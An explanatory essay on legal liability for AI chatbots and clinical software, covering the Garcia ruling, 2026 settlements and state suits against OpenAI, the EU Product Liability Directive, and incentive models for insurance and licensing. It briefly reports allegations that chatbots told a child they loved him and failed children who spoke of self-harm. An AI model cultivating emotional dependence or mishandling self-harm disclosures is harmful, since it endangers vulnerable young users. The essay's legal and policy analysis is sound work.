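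The line between design and speech will be hard to draw. Whether to check a user's age is plainly a design choice. If a chatbot tells a lonely boy that it loves him, the sentence is speech, but it may also result from a decision to train the chatbot to sound affectionate. Lawyers for families will argue that as much as possible is design, while companies will argue that the same things are speech.

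Garcia could therefore pursue claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among others. Conway dismissed her claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Google stayed in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped the company. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not find that either company had done anything wrong.

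The case never reached a jury because it settled in January 2026. It was one of five lawsuits by families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas that settled that month, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). The families alleged that the systems lacked verified age checks, an emergency procedure and a way to tell parents when a child spoke of self-harm.

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the design was defective, whether it caused a death, or how much of the responsibility belonged to Google. The court never finally decided whether a chatbot's output is speech, and it had not ruled on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A company could argue that the law covers chatbots, though a chatbot writes its own replies. Conway's ruling came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to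 follow it.

### The lawsuits of 2026

State governments have since sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, eight states filed on 14 October, and Oregon filed on 17 November. The cases are too new for their allegations to have been tested at trial.

Consumer-protection laws often let a state win a case by proving that a company misled the public about a product's safety, without proving that the product caused a particular death. The state can ask a court to order changes that would protect every child who uses the product, and to impose penalties. But penalties usually go to the state, so a successful case may do nothing for a family that has lost a child.

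OpenAI may defend itself against other private claims as it did against the claim by Adam Raine's family. It denied that ChatGPT caused his death, blamed his misuse of the product, and pointed to its terms, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. The misuse argument has a weakness, because American product law generally requires makers to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company whose product is popular with teenagers can foresee that some will use it without asking their parents.

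The dispute over causation may be more difficult for families. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a separate act, so a defendant's earlier carelessness did not count as the legal cause of the death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. A family may also have to answer evidence that the child was already suicidal. Showing that the chatbot worsened the child's condition could be enough, but this is much harder than showing that it said something terrible.

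A private lawsuit filed in November 2026 concerns Google's chatbot, Gemini, on a school laptop. A school that hands out laptops is somewhat like a hospital that makes its doctors use a particular program. It selects the product and controls some of the settings, while parents may not know the chatbot is there. Under the AMA's principle, the school would share responsibility for any harm it could have prevented. But American public schools often have legal immunity that limits claims against them, which gives families another reason to sue the technology company.

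Licensing boards have also begun to act. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint that Holland & Knight describe as the first of its kind by a state medical board. The question in such a case is whether a chatbot has engaged in regulated medical practice, which a board can try to stop before anyone is injured.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software, including AI, as a product, which directly settles one of the questions in *Garcia* under EU law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the previous rules still apply to older products unless their makers change them substantially.

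If the woman with the missed bleed lived in Germany and the new rules applied, she would not have to prove that the maker had been careless. She would have to prove three things:

1. The software was defective, meaning that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.
2. She suffered damage. This now includes medically recognised harm to a person's mental health, which could matter a great deal in cases about children.
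3. The defect caused the damage.

The directive also helps claimants with evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose what it knows. If the maker refuses, the court will presume that the software was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions, but it cannot avoid the rules with a disclaimer in its terms.

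A maker can be liable for an update that makes its software dangerous, or for failing to supply a safety update. British law is far less suited to such cases. Lawton and colleagues explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which came from the EU's older rules, does not seem to cover software supplied without hardware, and that it judges a product by its condition when it was supplied.

The new directive does not make companies pay for every wrong answer. If a maker states clearly that its product misses 5% of bleeds, and doctors reasonably expect that, one missed bleed may not prove a defect. The directive's introduction also says that information is not a product, which may revive the argument that Conway faced. A company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information, while a family could argue that the advice came from defective software.

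According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the EU's AI Act will require hospitals and other organisations using high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could help a patient prove what the software recommended, but an illness may take a year to appear, and the hospital may have deleted them by then.

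### What each rule gives people a reason to do

A company has a financial reason to repair its software if:

s × D > B

where *D* is the yearly cost of the injuries that the repair would prevent, *s* is the share of that cost the company would otherwise have to pay, and *B* is the yearly cost of the repair. Suppose that a flaw causes 40 injuries a year, each costing the victim $500,000. A repair would prevent half of them, so *D* is $10 million, and would cost $4 million. It is plainly worth making, but the company will save money by making it only if *s* is above 40%.

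If patients can sue only their doctors, *s* is zero. Doctors would want the repair but could not make it themselves, though their hospital could threaten to buy another product. If patients can sue the company but must prove that it was careless, perhaps one in ten will succeed. The repair would then save the company $1 million, and it would do better to leave the flaw alone. Under strict liability, patients would not have to prove carelessness. If half of the victims then recovered their losses, the repair would save $5 million and the company would make it. These shares are invented, but NSO notes that few negligent injuries of any kind lead to a claim, so the real shares are probably low.

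| Rule | Who pays | Who gains a reason to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of the doctor | Doctor or employer | The doctor, and the hospital that chose the software |
| Fault of the maker | Maker, if the patient can prove carelessness | The maker, but only where proof is feasible |
| Strict liability | Maker, with no need to prove carelessness | The maker, including for flaws that outsiders cannot explain |
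| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, and the maker through its premiums | The insurer, and the maker if premiums follow its record |
| A licence for AI | Nobody, unless the licence requires insurance | The maker, which could lose its right to operate |

Strict liability can also drive useful software off the market. Suppose that software prevents 100 serious injuries a year that doctors would have caused, and causes 20 others that no known design could avoid. If the company must pay for all 20 and earns nothing extra for preventing the 100, it may withdraw the product, leaving patients worse off. Doctors, meanwhile, would pay only for careless mistakes, so the law would favour them even where the software was safer. Under the European test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. This reduces the problem, but it brings back some of the argument about reasonable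 design that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

A start-up with $2 million in the bank cannot pay for 40 injuries, even if it is legally liable, and its owners may take risks because they can lose only what they have invested. Compulsory insurance, which the AMA wants, would protect patients when a company cannot pay. It would make software safer only if insurers could tell good products from bad ones, which is hard with so few past claims. Insurers could demand test results before setting a price, much as they inspect a factory before insuring it against fire.

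Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pay into a shared fund for injured patients. Patients might get money faster, and doctors would no longer carry the risk alone. But if every company paid the same rate, careful ones would subsidise careless ones, so contributions would have to rise with the harm each product caused.

The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician. Its members had earlier considered a resolution (AMA, 2026) calling for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Licensing the company would be easier to justify than licensing the software, because software has no money to compensate a harmed patient and no career to lose. A regulator could then require the company to carry insurance, ban disclaimers and demand regular tests before anybody is hurt.

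Withdrawing such a licence would affect far more people than suspending one doctor. It would stop every copy of a dangerous program on the same day, but it could also leave tens of thousands of people without their usual way of renewing a prescription. The regulator would need to arrange for clinicians to renew those prescriptions first, or it might hesitate to use its strongest power.
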